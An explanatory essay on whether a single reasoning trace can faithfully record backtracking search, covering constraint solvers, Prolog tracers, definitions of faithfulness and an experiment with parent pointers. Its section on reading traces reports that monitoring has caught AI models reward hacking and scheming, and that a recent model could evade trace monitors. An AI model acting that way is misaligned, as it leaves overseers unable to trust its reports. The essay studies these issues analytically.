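# Can a sequential reasoning trace faithfully represent non-linear search and backtracking?

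## Search, constraint propagation and written reasoning

Many problems, such as Sudoku and timetabling, have several unknowns, a few possible values for each, and rules about which values can go together. A program that solves such a problem tries a value, works out what follows from it, and goes back when it meets a contradiction, so its search forms a tree. A language model working on the same problem writes a single sequence of text before it answers. This text, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, often reads like an account of the same kind of search, with attempts, failures and fresh starts. Whether this sequence can faithfully record a tree depends on what a search consists of, how the model produces its text, and what "faithful" means, which is not fully settled.

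### Constraint satisfaction and search

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of a set of variables, a domain for each variable (the values still allowed for it), and constraints on which values may occur together. Apt, in *Explaining Constraint Programming*, writes such a problem as ⟨C ; x₁ ∈ D₁, …, xₙ ∈ Dₙ⟩ and treats each constraint as a set of permitted combinations of values. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain so that all the constraints hold. Apt calls a problem failed when a domain or constraint is empty, because it then has no solution. But a problem can have no solution even when no domain or constraint is empty, which is why solvers have to search.

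A small puzzle with five variables shows the gap. X is 1 or 4, U is 1 or 2, and P, Q and R are each 1, 2 or 3. P, Q and R must differ from one another and from X, and no constraint involves U. Of the 108 ways to fill in the variables, 12 are solutions, all with X = 4. If X is 1, P, Q and R need three different values, but only 2 and 3 are left. A person notices this quickly, but a solver that examines the variables two at a time cannot detect it.

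Constraint propagation repeatedly removes values that the constraints rule out, until no more can be removed. Its most popular form enforces arc consistency. For a constraint between two variables, this requires every value in either domain to have a partner in the other domain that the constraint permits, and propagation deletes any value without one. Once X is 1, the value 1 in the domains of P, Q and R has no permitted partner in X's domain, so propagation deletes it from all three. Propagation then stops, because P = 2 can go with Q = 3, P = 3 can go with Q = 2, and the same is true of the other pairs. Each pair is consistent, although the three together are impossible. According to Apt, local checks of this kind only approximate real consistency, and solvers use them because they take little computation.

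When propagation gets no further, the solver splits the problem by picking a variable and trying its values one at a time. Apt describes the result as a search tree in which propagation and splitting alternate. Each node is itself a constraint problem, and the leaves are problems that have either failed or clearly been solved. The search is easier to follow by hand if each node is treated as a partial assignment, with one branch for each value tried. A choice point is a node where more than one value can be tried. Backtracking means giving up a partial assignment and resuming from an earlier choice point, with the domains restored to their state at that point. Depth-first search, the simplest strategy, extends the current assignment as far as possible, then returns to the most recent choice point that still has an untried value.

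Here is a depth-first search on the puzzle that assigns the variables in the order X, U, P, Q, R, tries the smallest value first, and applies pairwise propagation after each assignment.

| Step | Assignment | What propagation leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X = 1 | P, Q, R each 2 or 3 | go on |
| 2 | U = 1 | no change | go on |
| 3 | P = 2 | Q and R both need 3 | dead end |
| 4 | P = 3 | Q and R both need 2 | dead end |
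| 5 | U = 2 | P, Q, R each 2 or 3 | go on |
| 6 | P = 2 | Q and R both need 3 | dead end |
| 7 | P = 3 | Q and R both need 2 | dead end |
| 8 | X = 4 | P, Q, R each 1, 2 or 3 | go on |
| 9 | U = 1 | no change | go on |
| 10 | P = 1 | Q, R each 2 or 3 | go on |
| 11 | Q = 2 | R must be 3 | solution |

The search makes eleven assignments and reaches four dead ends. R = 3 is not counted as an assignment because propagation has already left R only that value. Seven of the eleven assignments lie under X = 1, where there is no solution, and steps 5 to 7 repeat steps 2 to 4 with a different value of U, which had no part in the failure. Solvers can reduce this repetition with techniques such as backjumping (returning past several choice points to one that contributed to the failure) and nogoods (combinations of values recorded as impossible so that the solver does not try them again).

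The table lists the search steps in order, but some of them start from an earlier state than the one the previous step reached. Step 4 starts from the state after step 2, when P, Q and R each still had two possible values. Step 8 starts from the initial state, before X had a value. A solver makes these jumps by restoring a stored state.

### How a language model writes its reasoning

A language model has no such operation. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it adds them one at a time to the end of what is already there. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as a recursion. If Sₖ is all the text so far, beginning with the user's question, and M is the model, then

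Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ appends the new token. Each pass through M performs a limited amount of computation. Whatever one pass works out and a later pass needs must either go into the text or be worked out again, because only the text persists. (Models do keep a cache of intermediate results to save time, but it holds nothing that they could not recompute from the text.)

Levy and colleagues compare a model writing a reasoning trace to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add only one word in each interval. This person could solve quite long problems. But they would write whatever helped them in the next interval, perhaps in private abbreviations, and they might do several steps in their head and write only the result. An outsider reading the board could easily misunderstand how they solved the problem.

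Training does little to prevent this. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the prominent published recipes, the reward depends mainly on the final answer. DeepSeek, for example, trained its model R1-Zero with rewards for a correct answer and a proper format, and ignored the content of the trace. Such training rewards text that helps the model reach a correct answer, whether or not the text is a sound derivation.

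Because the model can only append text, it cannot erase a false start. Suppose it has written that P = 2 forces Q and R both to be 3, which is a contradiction. A solver would then restore the earlier domains, but the model's failed attempt remains part of the input to every later token. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, call this the "write-only" limitation of chain of thought. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) contrasts this with explicit tree search, which prunes failed branches, and suggests that keeping failed attempts may be an advantage because the model can use them as evidence about where to search next.

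Backtracking is possible in append-only text. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) constructs a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that returns to an earlier state by looking up the latest place in the text where that state occurs. This proof by construction shows that such a network can backtrack, but not whether trained models do.

Some systems are exceptions to the rule that everything written in a reasoning trace stays there. In PENCIL, built by Yang and colleagues, a fixed rule deletes the intermediate steps of each finished piece of reasoning and keeps only the result, much as a computer program discards a function's intermediate values once the function returns. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines the same rule with a separate memory. Another approach is to keep the search tree outside the model. *Agentic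 Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts ordinary chain of thought, in which each step has a single successor, with tree of thoughts, in which a controlling program has the model propose and evaluate several next steps, then runs a breadth-first or depth-first search over the proposals. The program does the backtracking and can record the tree in its own log, whereas ordinary chain of thought is a harder case because a single text has to contain everything.

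### Three senses of "faithful"

Constraint programmers and language model researchers mean different things by a faithful trace. In *Towards a Generic Trace for Rule Based Constraint Reasoning* (2012), Gonçalves da Silva Junior, Deransart and colleagues call a trace faithful if it loses no information about the solver's states, so that one can rebuild them from it. Such a trace is reconstructible. *FACT-E* (2026), a method for scoring the reasoning of language models, uses "intra-chain faithfulness" to mean that steps depend logically on one another and that their content is correct. This concerns the validity of steps, where a written step is valid if its conclusion follows from the grounds it states. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the question to influence the answer through the written text rather than through a shortcut that bypasses it. This concerns the trace's causal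 role in producing the answer, and the natural test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes.

A log can be reconstructible and still contain an invalid step. Suppose a solver for the puzzle has a bug and deletes 3 from the domain of R whenever it sets U to 1. Its log lists every assignment, deletion and return, so an engineer can rebuild every state from it and will find the bug that way. But the deletion is invalid, because no constraint connects U with R.

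A short argument can also justify the answer. X cannot be 1, because P, Q and R would then have only two values to share among the three of them. So X is 4, and U = 1, P = 1, Q = 2, R = 3 breaks no rule. This argument is valid, but nobody could recover the eleven assignments from it, or even tell that there had been a search. A solver that went through all four dead ends and a person who spotted the clash at once could both have written it. It is the better of the two texts for a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

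A trace can also affect a computation even when its entries are false as written. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, a sequence from counting problems in which each term depends on all the earlier ones) but adds 10 to every term when writing it and subtracts 10 when reading it back. The written record is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Every entry is false if read as a Catalan number, but the program still uses the entries to compute later ones. If the 15 is changed to a 16, the next entry becomes 26 instead of 24.

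Conversely, models sometimes seem to write sound reasoning that has no effect on their answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a chain of thought can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. Such text may be a flawless derivation, but it had no causal role if an experimenter could replace it and get the same answer.

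Researchers have measured the validity of traces well, at least in small models. Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a synthetic set of grade-school arithmetic problems that comes with a complete list of which quantity depends on which, so that a program can check each step of a trace. In one problem, the number of organs in a manatee is its salivary glands plus its ilea. A trace that adds the number of manatees in the salt marsh instead of the salivary glands fails the check, even though both numbers happen to be 21 and the sum is right. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model of 124 million parameters on only valid traces. On the hardest test problems, which needed more operations than any in training, 31.6% of the model's correct answers came with an invalid trace, and more than half of those traces had no errors of form or arithmetic. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues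 (2025) trained models to write out searches through mazes and likewise found that correct paths often followed invalid traces.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. A model trained on traces belonging to other problems still answered 82% of questions of familiar difficulty correctly, but nearly all of that success was on short problems. At fifteen operations its accuracy was about 20%, little better than the 15% from always answering zero. The results from light scrambling are more informative. With a tenth of the training text shuffled, the model scored 60% on the hardest problems, against 58% for the model trained on clean traces, even though none of its traces passed the checker. The researchers do not conclude from this that traces have no effect on the answers, and they did not measure whether a trace records the computation behind the answer.

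Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide the subject somewhat differently, into four requirements that a faithful trace must meet together. Causal relevance (altering a step should matter to the conclusion) and causal dependence (the conclusion should really rest on the stated reasoning) both belong to causal role. Soundness is close to validity. Completeness, the disclosure of all the critical causes, is closest to reconstructibility but much weaker, since Barez and colleagues say explicitly that the text need not match the internal computation piece by piece. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also combines two of the senses, and counts a trace as faithful when the steps the model relies on are the ones the text presents as support.

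Their examples show how a single trace can fail in several ways. In one, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and some lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides. The step that gave 16 is invalid, and the text is also incomplete because it doesn't show the correction. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly using internal features that work like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits, which is valid but leaves out those features.

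The sum also shows why a language model's trace is harder to check than a constraint solver's. Constraint programmers decide in advance what counts as a state of the solver, so they can compare the rebuilt states with the real ones. Nobody has such a list of states for a language model. The question of whether the text determines a search has a definite answer, but finding out whether the model carried out that search takes evidence from inside the network or from experiments on the text.

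### What people use traces for

How people read these traces now matters to both researchers and companies. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, and in 40% of the 35 on medical AI, the central claims relied on the trace as an account of what the model was doing. Companies also read traces to supervise their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the task), scheming and deliberate hallucination among the behaviors that reading traces has already revealed.

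These readers need different things from a trace. Someone checking a proof that X cannot be 1 needs only valid steps. A developer who wants to know why a model spent most of its effort on a hopeless branch needs to reconstruct the search. A safety monitor who reads that a model considered a forbidden shortcut and dropped it needs to know whether the shortcut still influenced the answer, because if it did, the model never really rejected it. Readers often do not have the trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return the raw text, a summary or neither, depending on the setting, while OpenAI's reasoning models expose only summaries. A summary may leave out the dead ends even if every sentence in it is correct.

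The written share of the reasoning may also be shrinking. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor through its traces than earlier models and can do far more tasks without writing a trace. OpenAI says models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade them. It calls preserving the monitorability of traces a core goal of its research.

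Korbak takes a more hopeful view in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, arguing that a transformer has to use its trace as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that researchers have overstated the case for unfaithfulness by testing models on problems they could solve without writing anything down. If this is right, the need for a trace depends heavily on the size of the search. A strong model might be able to search this puzzle's eleven assignments without writing out any of them, so its trace could contribute nothing to the solution. Searching thousands of assignments without the text would be much harder.

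## What a record must contain for the search to be rebuilt from it

The table of the puzzle's search has no column for the state each assignment starts from. Readers can tell that step 8 goes back to the initial state only if they know the rule the solver follows. The information a record must contain therefore depends on what its reader already knows about the process. Researchers in logic and constraint programming have made this dependence precise.

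### States, events and the condition for faithfulness

The theory comes mainly from Pierre Deransart, Mireille Ducassé, Gérard Ferrand and colleagues, who worked on tracers, the tools that print a program's steps as it runs. *Observational Semantics of the Prolog Resolution Box Model* (Deransart, Ducassé and Ferrand, 2007) assumes an observer who can see only a process's trace. It distinguishes the virtual trace, which is the sequence of states the process goes through with the type of action that led to each, from the actual trace, which is what the tracer writes. In the puzzle's search, each virtual state would include every domain, the tree so far and the stored state of every choice point. Writing all of this out after each step would be inefficient, so *Towards a Generic Framework to Generate Explanatory Traces of Constraint Solving* (Deransart and Oliveira, 2009) describes the actual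 trace as a compressed form that observers must be able to decompress.

The simplest version of the definition is the one that Deransart (2011) gives in *Generic Traces and Constraints, GenTra4CP revisited*. Let s₀ be the initial state, rᵢ the type of the i-th action, sᵢ the state it leads to, and aᵢ the event that the tracer writes for it. The two traces are then

virtual: s₀, (r₁, s₁), (r₂, s₂), …

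actual: s₀, a₁, a₂, …

An extraction function E turns the virtual trace into the actual one, and a reconstruction function I goes the other way. Both work one step at a time:

aᵢ = Eₗ(sᵢ₋₁, rᵢ, sᵢ)

(rᵢ, sᵢ) = Iₗ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

The subscript l marks the local, one-step version of each function. A trace is faithful if I is the inverse of E, so that extracting a trace and then reconstructing from it returns the original sequence of states.

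It is enough to check this for single steps. The local condition is that

Iₗ(s, Eₗ(s, r, s′)) = (r, s′)

for every step that the process can take from a state s to a state s′ by an action r. The rest follows by induction. The reader knows s₀. If the reader has correctly rebuilt the state sᵢ₋₁, then applying Iₗ to that state and the event aᵢ gives the right action and the right next state sᵢ. So the reader can rebuild every state in turn, however long the trace is.

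Two different steps from the same state must never produce the same event, but events can otherwise repeat. "P = 2" occurs at steps 3 and 6 of the puzzle's search without causing confusion, because a reader who has followed the record knows that U is 1 at step 3 and 2 at step 6.

### Byrd's box model

The best-known trace of a backtracking search comes from the programming language Prolog and is older than this theory. A Prolog program consists of clauses such as "p holds if q and r hold". To answer a query, the system looks for a clause that could establish it, tries to establish each condition in turn, and backtracks when one fails. In the proceedings of the *Logic Programming Workshop*, Byrd (1980) pictured each goal as a box with four ports. Execution enters by Call when the system first tries the goal and leaves by Exit when the goal succeeds. If a later goal fails, execution re-enters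 by Redo to look for another way to succeed. It leaves by Fail when no way to succeed remains. The tracer prints a line each time execution passes through a port, with a number that identifies the box.

In Byrd's small example program, p needs q and r. The goal q has two clauses, one needing s and the other needing t, and r needs a and b. The program states s and a as facts and has nothing for b or t, so the query p must fail. The complete trace has twenty lines. Here each forward line is shown next to the line that later reverses it, and the numbers give the order of printing.

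| Forward | Reversed by |
|---|---|
| 1. Call p | 20. Fail p |
| 2. Call q | 19. Fail q |
| 3. Call s | 16. Fail s |
| 4. Exit s | 15. Redo s |
| 5. Exit q | 14. Redo q |
| 6. Call r | 13. Fail r |
| 7. Call a | 12. Fail a |
| 8. Exit a | 11. Redo a |
| 9. Call b | 10. Fail b |
| 17. Call t | 18. Fail t |

When b fails at line 10, the only choice point left is q, which has a second clause. The search goes back through everything since that choice in lines 10 to 16, one port at a time, and then tries t at line 17.

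Byrd insisted on these intermediate lines. Earlier tracers returned straight to the choice point, and Byrd complained that in a large program such a jump leaves the programmer asking "where am I now?" A forward step moves only a short way in the program's text, to the clauses for the next goal, but a backward step may land any distance away. Retracing the path keeps backward steps as short as forward ones. It also shows why the search resumes at q, because the reader passes each later goal on the way back and sees that it has no alternatives.

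Deransart and colleagues nevertheless side with the people who built the jumping tracers. They argue that because each box has its own number, a trace can give the number of the box where the search resumes and leave out the route to it. On Byrd's example, their simplified model would print lines 10, 13 and 14 and then go on to t. A reader can work out the four missing lines by reversing lines 3, 4, 7 and 8, so nothing is lost.

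This settles whether the search can be rebuilt, but Byrd's complaint about how hard that is for a person still applies. Pfingsten and Hemann (2025), in *Visualizing miniKanren Search with a Fine-Grained Small-Step Semantics*, note that the box model underlies most Prolog tracers, that its traces can be very long, and that users have to piece together the program's logical structure in their heads. A drawing of the tree shows the backtracking points more clearly, but it too becomes cluttered for a complex program.

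The box model also departs slightly from the one-step condition, because a Call line does not show whether the goal matched a plain fact or a clause with further conditions. The next line is an Exit from the same box if the goal matched a fact, and a Call of a new box if it matched a clause with conditions. Deransart and colleagues therefore rebuild each step from two successive events, though they point out that the tracer could avoid this by marking whether each goal matched a fact.

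### The puzzle as a solver trace

A constraint solver's trace needs more event types than a Prolog trace because the solver also deletes values from variables' domains. GenTra4CP, a trace format from a 2004 French research project, covers both the search and the propagation. According to the project's website, Tra4CP, the purpose was to let people build debugging tools almost independently of any particular solver. These are GenTra4CP's event types.

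| Event | What it records |
|---|---|
| new variable | a variable and its initial domain |
| new constraint | a constraint |
| post | a constraint that the solver starts to apply |
| remove | a constraint that the solver stops applying |
| choice point | a new node from which the search can branch |
| back to | the node returned to and the node left |
| failure, solution | a leaf of the tree |
| restore | a variable and the values put back into its domain |
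| reduce | a constraint, a variable and the values deleted from its domain |
| reject | a constraint that the current domains cannot satisfy |
| suspend | an active constraint that the solver sets aside |
| awake | a suspended constraint that becomes active again |
| solved | a constraint that holds whichever remaining values the variables take |
| schedule | a pending change, such as a smaller domain, that the solver takes up next |

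The table below shows the first four steps of the puzzle's search in GenTra4CP's terms. It leaves out the declarations at the start and the events that suspend, schedule and awaken constraints. Each assignment appears in it as a constraint that the solver posts. Each reduce event covers one variable, as in the early trace model of *Prototyping CLP(FD) Tracers*, so deleting 1 from three domains takes three events.

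| Line | Event | Domains the reader can now rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | choice point n0 | X: 1, 4; U: 1, 2; P, Q, R: 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | post X = 1 | no change |
| 3 | reduce X, delete 4 | X: 1 |
| 4–6 | reduce P, Q and R, delete 1 from each | P, Q, R: 2, 3 |
| 7 | choice point n1 | no change |
| 8 | post U = 1 | no change |
| 9 | reduce U, delete 2 | U: 1 |
| 10 | choice point n2 | no change |
| 11 | post P = 2 | no change |
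| 12 | reduce P, delete 3 | P: 2 |
| 13–14 | reduce Q and R, delete 2 from each | Q, R: 3 |
| 15 | reject Q ≠ R | no change |
| 16 | failure n3 | no change |
| 17 | back to n2 from n3 | X: 1; U: 1; P, Q, R: 2, 3 |
| 18 | post P = 3 | no change |
| 19 | reduce P, delete 2 | P: 3 |
| 20–21 | reduce Q and R, delete 3 from each | Q, R: 2 |
| 22 | reject Q ≠ R | no change |
| 23 | failure n4 | no change |
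| 24 | back to n1 from n4 | X: 1; U: 1, 2; P, Q, R: 2, 3 |

Line 17 changes three domains at once and lists none of them. A reader can still recover them because Deransart defines the state to include the current domains and constraints, and the set of nodes with the solver state stored at each. A "choice point" event adds the current state to this store, and a "back to" event replaces the current state with the stored one. A reader who has followed the trace from the start has built the same store, so the name n2 is enough to identify the domains to restore. Without line 17, the reader would take Q to be 3, and line 20 would then seem to leave Q with no values.

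A record must contain whatever its reader cannot work out from the state and the rules of the search. Suppose line 24 read only "back". A reader who knew that the solver was depth-first could still interpret it, because n2 has no untried values left and n1 is the most recent choice point that has any. But if the solver could return to any earlier node and pick any variable there, as some can, "back" followed by "post U = 2" could mean a return to n1, where X is 1, or to n0, where X can still be 1 or 4. Two different steps from the same state would then produce the same event, which breaks the local condition.

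GenTra4CP can also record a return to an earlier node without naming it. The solver can remove the constraint P = 2 and then restore 3 to P, 2 to Q and 2 to R. This takes four events instead of one "back to" event, but the reader does not need to store earlier states.

A serial record can represent a branching search without loss if it names the state the search returns to each time it backtracks, or if the reader knows a rule that makes those names unnecessary. In a language model's trace, a parent pointer, which names the earlier state from which a new step starts, would serve the same purpose as the node name after "back to".

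A search can start one branch before finishing another. In miniKanren, a family of logic programming languages, the system suspends a branch partway through, works on others and resumes it later. Pfingsten and Hemann give a query for which Prolog finds the answers turtle, cat, dog and fish in that order, while miniKanren finds fish, turtle, dog and cat. They describe such a search as a sequence of single, fully determined steps by including the whole search tree, with its suspended branches, in the state. A visualizer built on this description lets users step forward and backward through the sequence.

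### Faithful to what?

Whether a trace is faithful depends on what a state includes, which the definition leaves open. Deransart and colleagues describe a Prolog run with nine components but claim faithfulness for only four: the tree, the current node, the numbering of the nodes, and the goal at each node. The full proof is in a longer French version of the paper, *Une sémantique observationnelle du modèle des boîtes* (2007). The components they leave out include the list of clauses still to be tried at each node. Someone who reads Byrd's trace without the program can therefore rebuild the tree explored by line 5, but cannot tell at that point that q has a second clause left to try.

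Their analysis also showed that the depth of each goal in the tree, which Prolog tracers usually print, is not needed for the reconstruction. Without the goal names, a reader could still rebuild the shape of the tree from the box numbers and ports, but its nodes would have no labels.

Deransart defines two ways of making a trace coarser. A subtrace keeps some components of the state and drops others, as long as nothing it keeps is computed from something it drops. A derivation maps a detailed trace to a less detailed one and may merge several events into one. The puzzle's original table is a derivation of the solver trace, with row 3 merging lines 11 to 16 and row 4 merging lines 17 to 23. The table faithfully records the domains after each round of propagation, but not whether P or Q lost the value 1 first, which could matter to a developer studying how the propagation works.

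A subtrace may omit important information. The solver PaLM explains each value it deletes by storing the constraints that caused the deletion. When Deransart compared PaLM's trace with GenTra4CP, he set these explanations aside because the format's formal rules do not include them. The resulting trace can be faithful by the definition and still omit the reasons PaLM recorded.

Programmers choose such levels in practice, because complete traces are often too long to read. In *Prolog Debugging Facilities*, Byrd (1981) gives a full trace of a query about Abraham's descendants, then imagines the reader asking whether all of it is necessary. Byrd's debugger has a "skip" command that prints nothing until execution leaves the current box. The trace then shows whether the goal succeeded but not the search inside it.

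### Why a language model's trace is different

A solver's designers choose its states and write its tracer, so they can check the tracer against a specification. Ducassé, Langevine and Deransart (2003), in *Rigorous design of tracers*, recommend writing formal rules for each event, deriving a slow prototype from them, and comparing its traces with those of the fast tracer built into the solver. The rules also help readers, because each one specifies when its event can occur. A reader who knows the rule for "reject" can infer from that event that no other constraint had already been rejected, although the trace does not record this. Ducassé and colleagues remark that users of most tracers have to guess this kind of information.

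One such check found that PaLM's tracer printed "reduce, awake" where the format requires "reduce, suspend, schedule, awake", and Deransart concluded that the published description of PaLM had not complied with the format after all. Four solvers produced GenTra4CP traces during the project, but nobody used the format afterwards. Deransart blames the small size of the group behind it, some technical gaps and its restriction to one kind of constraint.

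A language model has no such list of states, and two obvious ways of defining its state make faithfulness trivial. If the state is the text written so far, the trace contains the state by definition. If the state is everything the network computes while writing, anyone who has the model can recompute it by feeding the text back in, so the trace is again faithful. Neither definition helps a reader learn what the model was searching for or which options it had ruled out. For that, the state would have to consist of things like domains and open choice points, and no one has shown how a model's text would be extracted from them.

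Deransart and colleagues observe that a reconstruction function always exists, whereas an extraction function may not. This makes it risky to read a chain of thought as a search, because a reader can always interpret "wait, let's try X = 4" as a return to n0 and draw the tree accordingly. That tree is evidence about the model only if the text came from search states like the ones drawn.

Researchers can assume a search procedure and test the text against it. Suppose a model writes out all eleven assignments of the puzzle in order. The text fits a depth-first search with pairwise propagation. But the model could have produced the same text if it had determined at once that X cannot be 1 and had written the dead ends because its training examples contained them. Suppose instead that the model leaves out steps 5 to 7 and goes straight from the second dead end to X = 4. The text no longer fits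 the depth-first search, but it does fit a solver that uses backjumping, which would skip the second value of U. Researchers who train a model on the logs of a known solver at least know which procedure to test first. With an ordinary reasoning model, a mismatch may mean that the text misreports the search or that the researchers assumed the wrong procedure.

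## Marking branches in a single line of text

A language model working on the puzzle might set X = 1 and U = 1, find that P = 2 and P = 3 both fail, and then write "that fails too, so go back and try the other value". The other value could be U = 2 or X = 4. If the next words are "try P = 2", the reader still can't tell which was meant, because P can be 2 in either case. As with the bare "back" in a solver's trace, a depth-first rule would resolve the ambiguity, here in favour of U = 2. But a model's prose rarely includes such a rule, and the model need not follow one.

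A depth-first record can also remove the ambiguity without naming any states, by marking every step back separately. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* proves that two kinds of mark, "down" for a move to a new child node and "back" for a return to the parent, are enough to fix the shape of a tree. Searching a whole tree of n nodes and returning to the start takes 2(n − 1) marks, because the search crosses each branch once in each direction. In the puzzle, two "back" marks after P = 3 fails return the search to the node where the solver chooses U, and three return it to the node where the solver chooses X. The puzzle's search takes eleven "down" marks and seven "back" marks, since it stops at the solution instead of returning to the start. A reader also needs the variable and value for each "down".

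This code does not work for best-first search, which scores each open node by its estimated distance to the goal and expands the node with the best score, wherever it lies in the tree. Like miniKanren's search, best-first search can return to a branch it left half explored. The two marks cannot express that return, because "down" always creates a new node. The record needs parent pointers, or enough other detail for the reader to work out where each step starts.

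### The LinTree experiment

In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) tested whether parent pointers help a language model search. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters, and three kinds of problem. In Blocks World, the model rearranges four to ten blocks on three stacks into a target arrangement. In Navigation, it finds a route across a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell has a 35% chance of being an obstacle. In Sokoban, it pushes two boxes onto two goal squares.

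For each kind of problem, the researchers ran an ordinary best-first search program on 20,000 training examples and wrote out its searches in two formats. Both formats list every expansion (an action and the state it leads to), but only one includes parent pointers. Here is the start of a Navigation search from row 7, column 6, put into words.

| Without pointers | With pointers |
|---|---|
| up, reaching (6,6) | from state 0, up, reaching state 1 at (6,6) |
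| up, reaching (5,6) | from state 1, up, reaching state 2 at (5,6) |
| left hits a wall at (5,5) | left hits a wall at (5,5) |
| left, reaching (6,5) | from state 1, left, reaching state 3 at (6,5) |

The last line starts from (6,6), although the search had just been at (5,6). Only the right-hand column states this, but a reader of the left-hand column can work it out, because a move left that ends at (6,5) must have begun at (6,6). The other two domains are similar. A Blocks World action names the block's old position, so a reader can undo it. In Sokoban, a box next to the player may have been there already or may have just been pushed there, so there are two possible starting states, but the earlier text will normally contain only one of them. So when every line is correct, a reader can reconstruct the search completely or almost completely from either format, and the pointer mainly spares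 them a calculation.

The pointer matters more when a line is wrong. "From state 2, left, reaching (6,5)" is a visible error, because state 2 is (5,6) and a move left from there leads to (5,5). Without the pointer, the same mistake would look like a correct move from (6,6).

Kang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on each format, first to imitate the written searches and then by reinforcement learning on another 20,000 problems. The reward was zero unless the search was valid and the final plan correct. Otherwise it was

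R = 1 − λ(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹),

where N is the number of expansions, λ is 0.005 and γ is 0.99. A correct search with 50 expansions earns about 0.80, and even a very long one earns more than 0.5, so the model gains by searching less but never by giving up correctness. Unlike the usual recipes for reasoning models, this reward also depends on a valid trace.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, followed by the average number of expansions.

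| Method | Blocks World | Navigation | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pointers, imitation only | 90.0%, 9.1 | 90.6%, 15.4 | 74.8%, 68.2 |
| Pointers, imitation only | 89.6%, 9.1 | 95.2%, 15.6 | 85.6%, 73.3 |
| No pointers, after reinforcement learning | 97.3%, 8.3 | 94.9%, 14.8 | 85.9%, 63.5 |
| Pointers, after reinforcement learning | 100%, 7.3 | 100%, 14.3 | 89.6%, 52.8 |
| Best-first search with a trained heuristic | 99.8%, 8.6 | 100%, 17.0 | 99.1%, 64.1 |

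After reinforcement learning, the copy with pointers succeeded more often and used fewer expansions in every domain. In Sokoban, the gap in success is about two and a half times its standard error and the gap in expansions about twice, so the reduction in expansions is a little less certain. These standard errors reflect the choice of test problems but not the variation between training runs.

For the last row of the table, an outside program keeps the tree, and the same language model only scores possible moves. The model is given the current state, the move and the goal, but none of the history. Kang and colleagues tested whether a model searches better when given the whole history. Without pointers, that model solved fewer problems than the outside program in all three domains. With pointers, it did at least as well in Blocks World and Navigation, and it needed fewer expansions in all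 three domains.

It still solved fewer Sokoban problems, 89.6% against 99.1%. Kang and colleagues suggest that errors build up over long searches because the model has to work out each new position itself, while the outside program always computes it correctly. When they prevented the model from writing illegal moves, its success rate rose to 98.9%, with 54.7 expansions. This is only possible with pointers, because whether "left" is legal depends on where the move starts, and without a pointer the text doesn't show that until the model has written the resulting position.

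The pointers also help the model copy out its final plan. In one Sokoban example from the training data, they lead from the goal back through states 12, 11, 5, 2, 1 and 0, which gives the five moves of the solution in reverse. Without pointers, the model has to infer each of those links. After reinforcement learning, 71% of the Sokoban failures without pointers were cases where the search had reached the goal but the model wrote the wrong plan, compared with 45% with pointers. Such cases made up roughly 10% of all Sokoban problems without pointers and 5% with them, while other failures made up about 4% and 6%. The higher success rate with pointers therefore seems to come from reading the plan off a finished search more accurately, rather than from reaching the goal more often. However, the two counts are not quite comparable, because for the format without pointers the researchers counted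 any path through the visited states as a plan that the search had found. This may make its searches look more successful than they were.

In Navigation, neither copy learned to search validly until the traces also listed the moves that hit walls. Kang and colleagues think this is because the heuristic strongly favours some directions. If the trace omits a blocked move, the order of the remaining moves no longer matches the heuristic's ranking, and the model has more trouble learning the rule behind it.

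These results show that pointers are useful to the model, but not that they are faithful. A pointer to state 1 passes the check if the written move leads from state 1 to the next state, even if the network settled on a promising cell first and then wrote whichever pointer fitted it. An experimenter could investigate this by changing a pointer mid-trace and seeing how the model continues, whereas Kang and colleagues compared whole training formats. Their evidence also comes from one small model and three puzzles with exact rules and fully visible states. They leave open how the benefit changes with larger models, and say that open-ended reasoning would need further design work.

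### Networks built by hand to search

Researchers can also choose a network's weights by hand so that its trace records a search. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* does this for depth-first search with a two-layer network. Each entry in the trace holds the current node, its parent, its neighbours and the nodes visited so far. The first layer checks whether the current node has an unvisited neighbour. If it does, one part of the second layer looks up that neighbour and the search moves there. If not, another part finds the parent's entry earlier in the trace and the search resumes from it.

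The parent's first entry is enough for backtracking. The paper also extends the network to compute the Strahler number, a measure of how heavily a tree branches. To do this, the network has to combine results from finished branches, so it has to look up the parent's latest entry. The first entry was written before those branches were explored.

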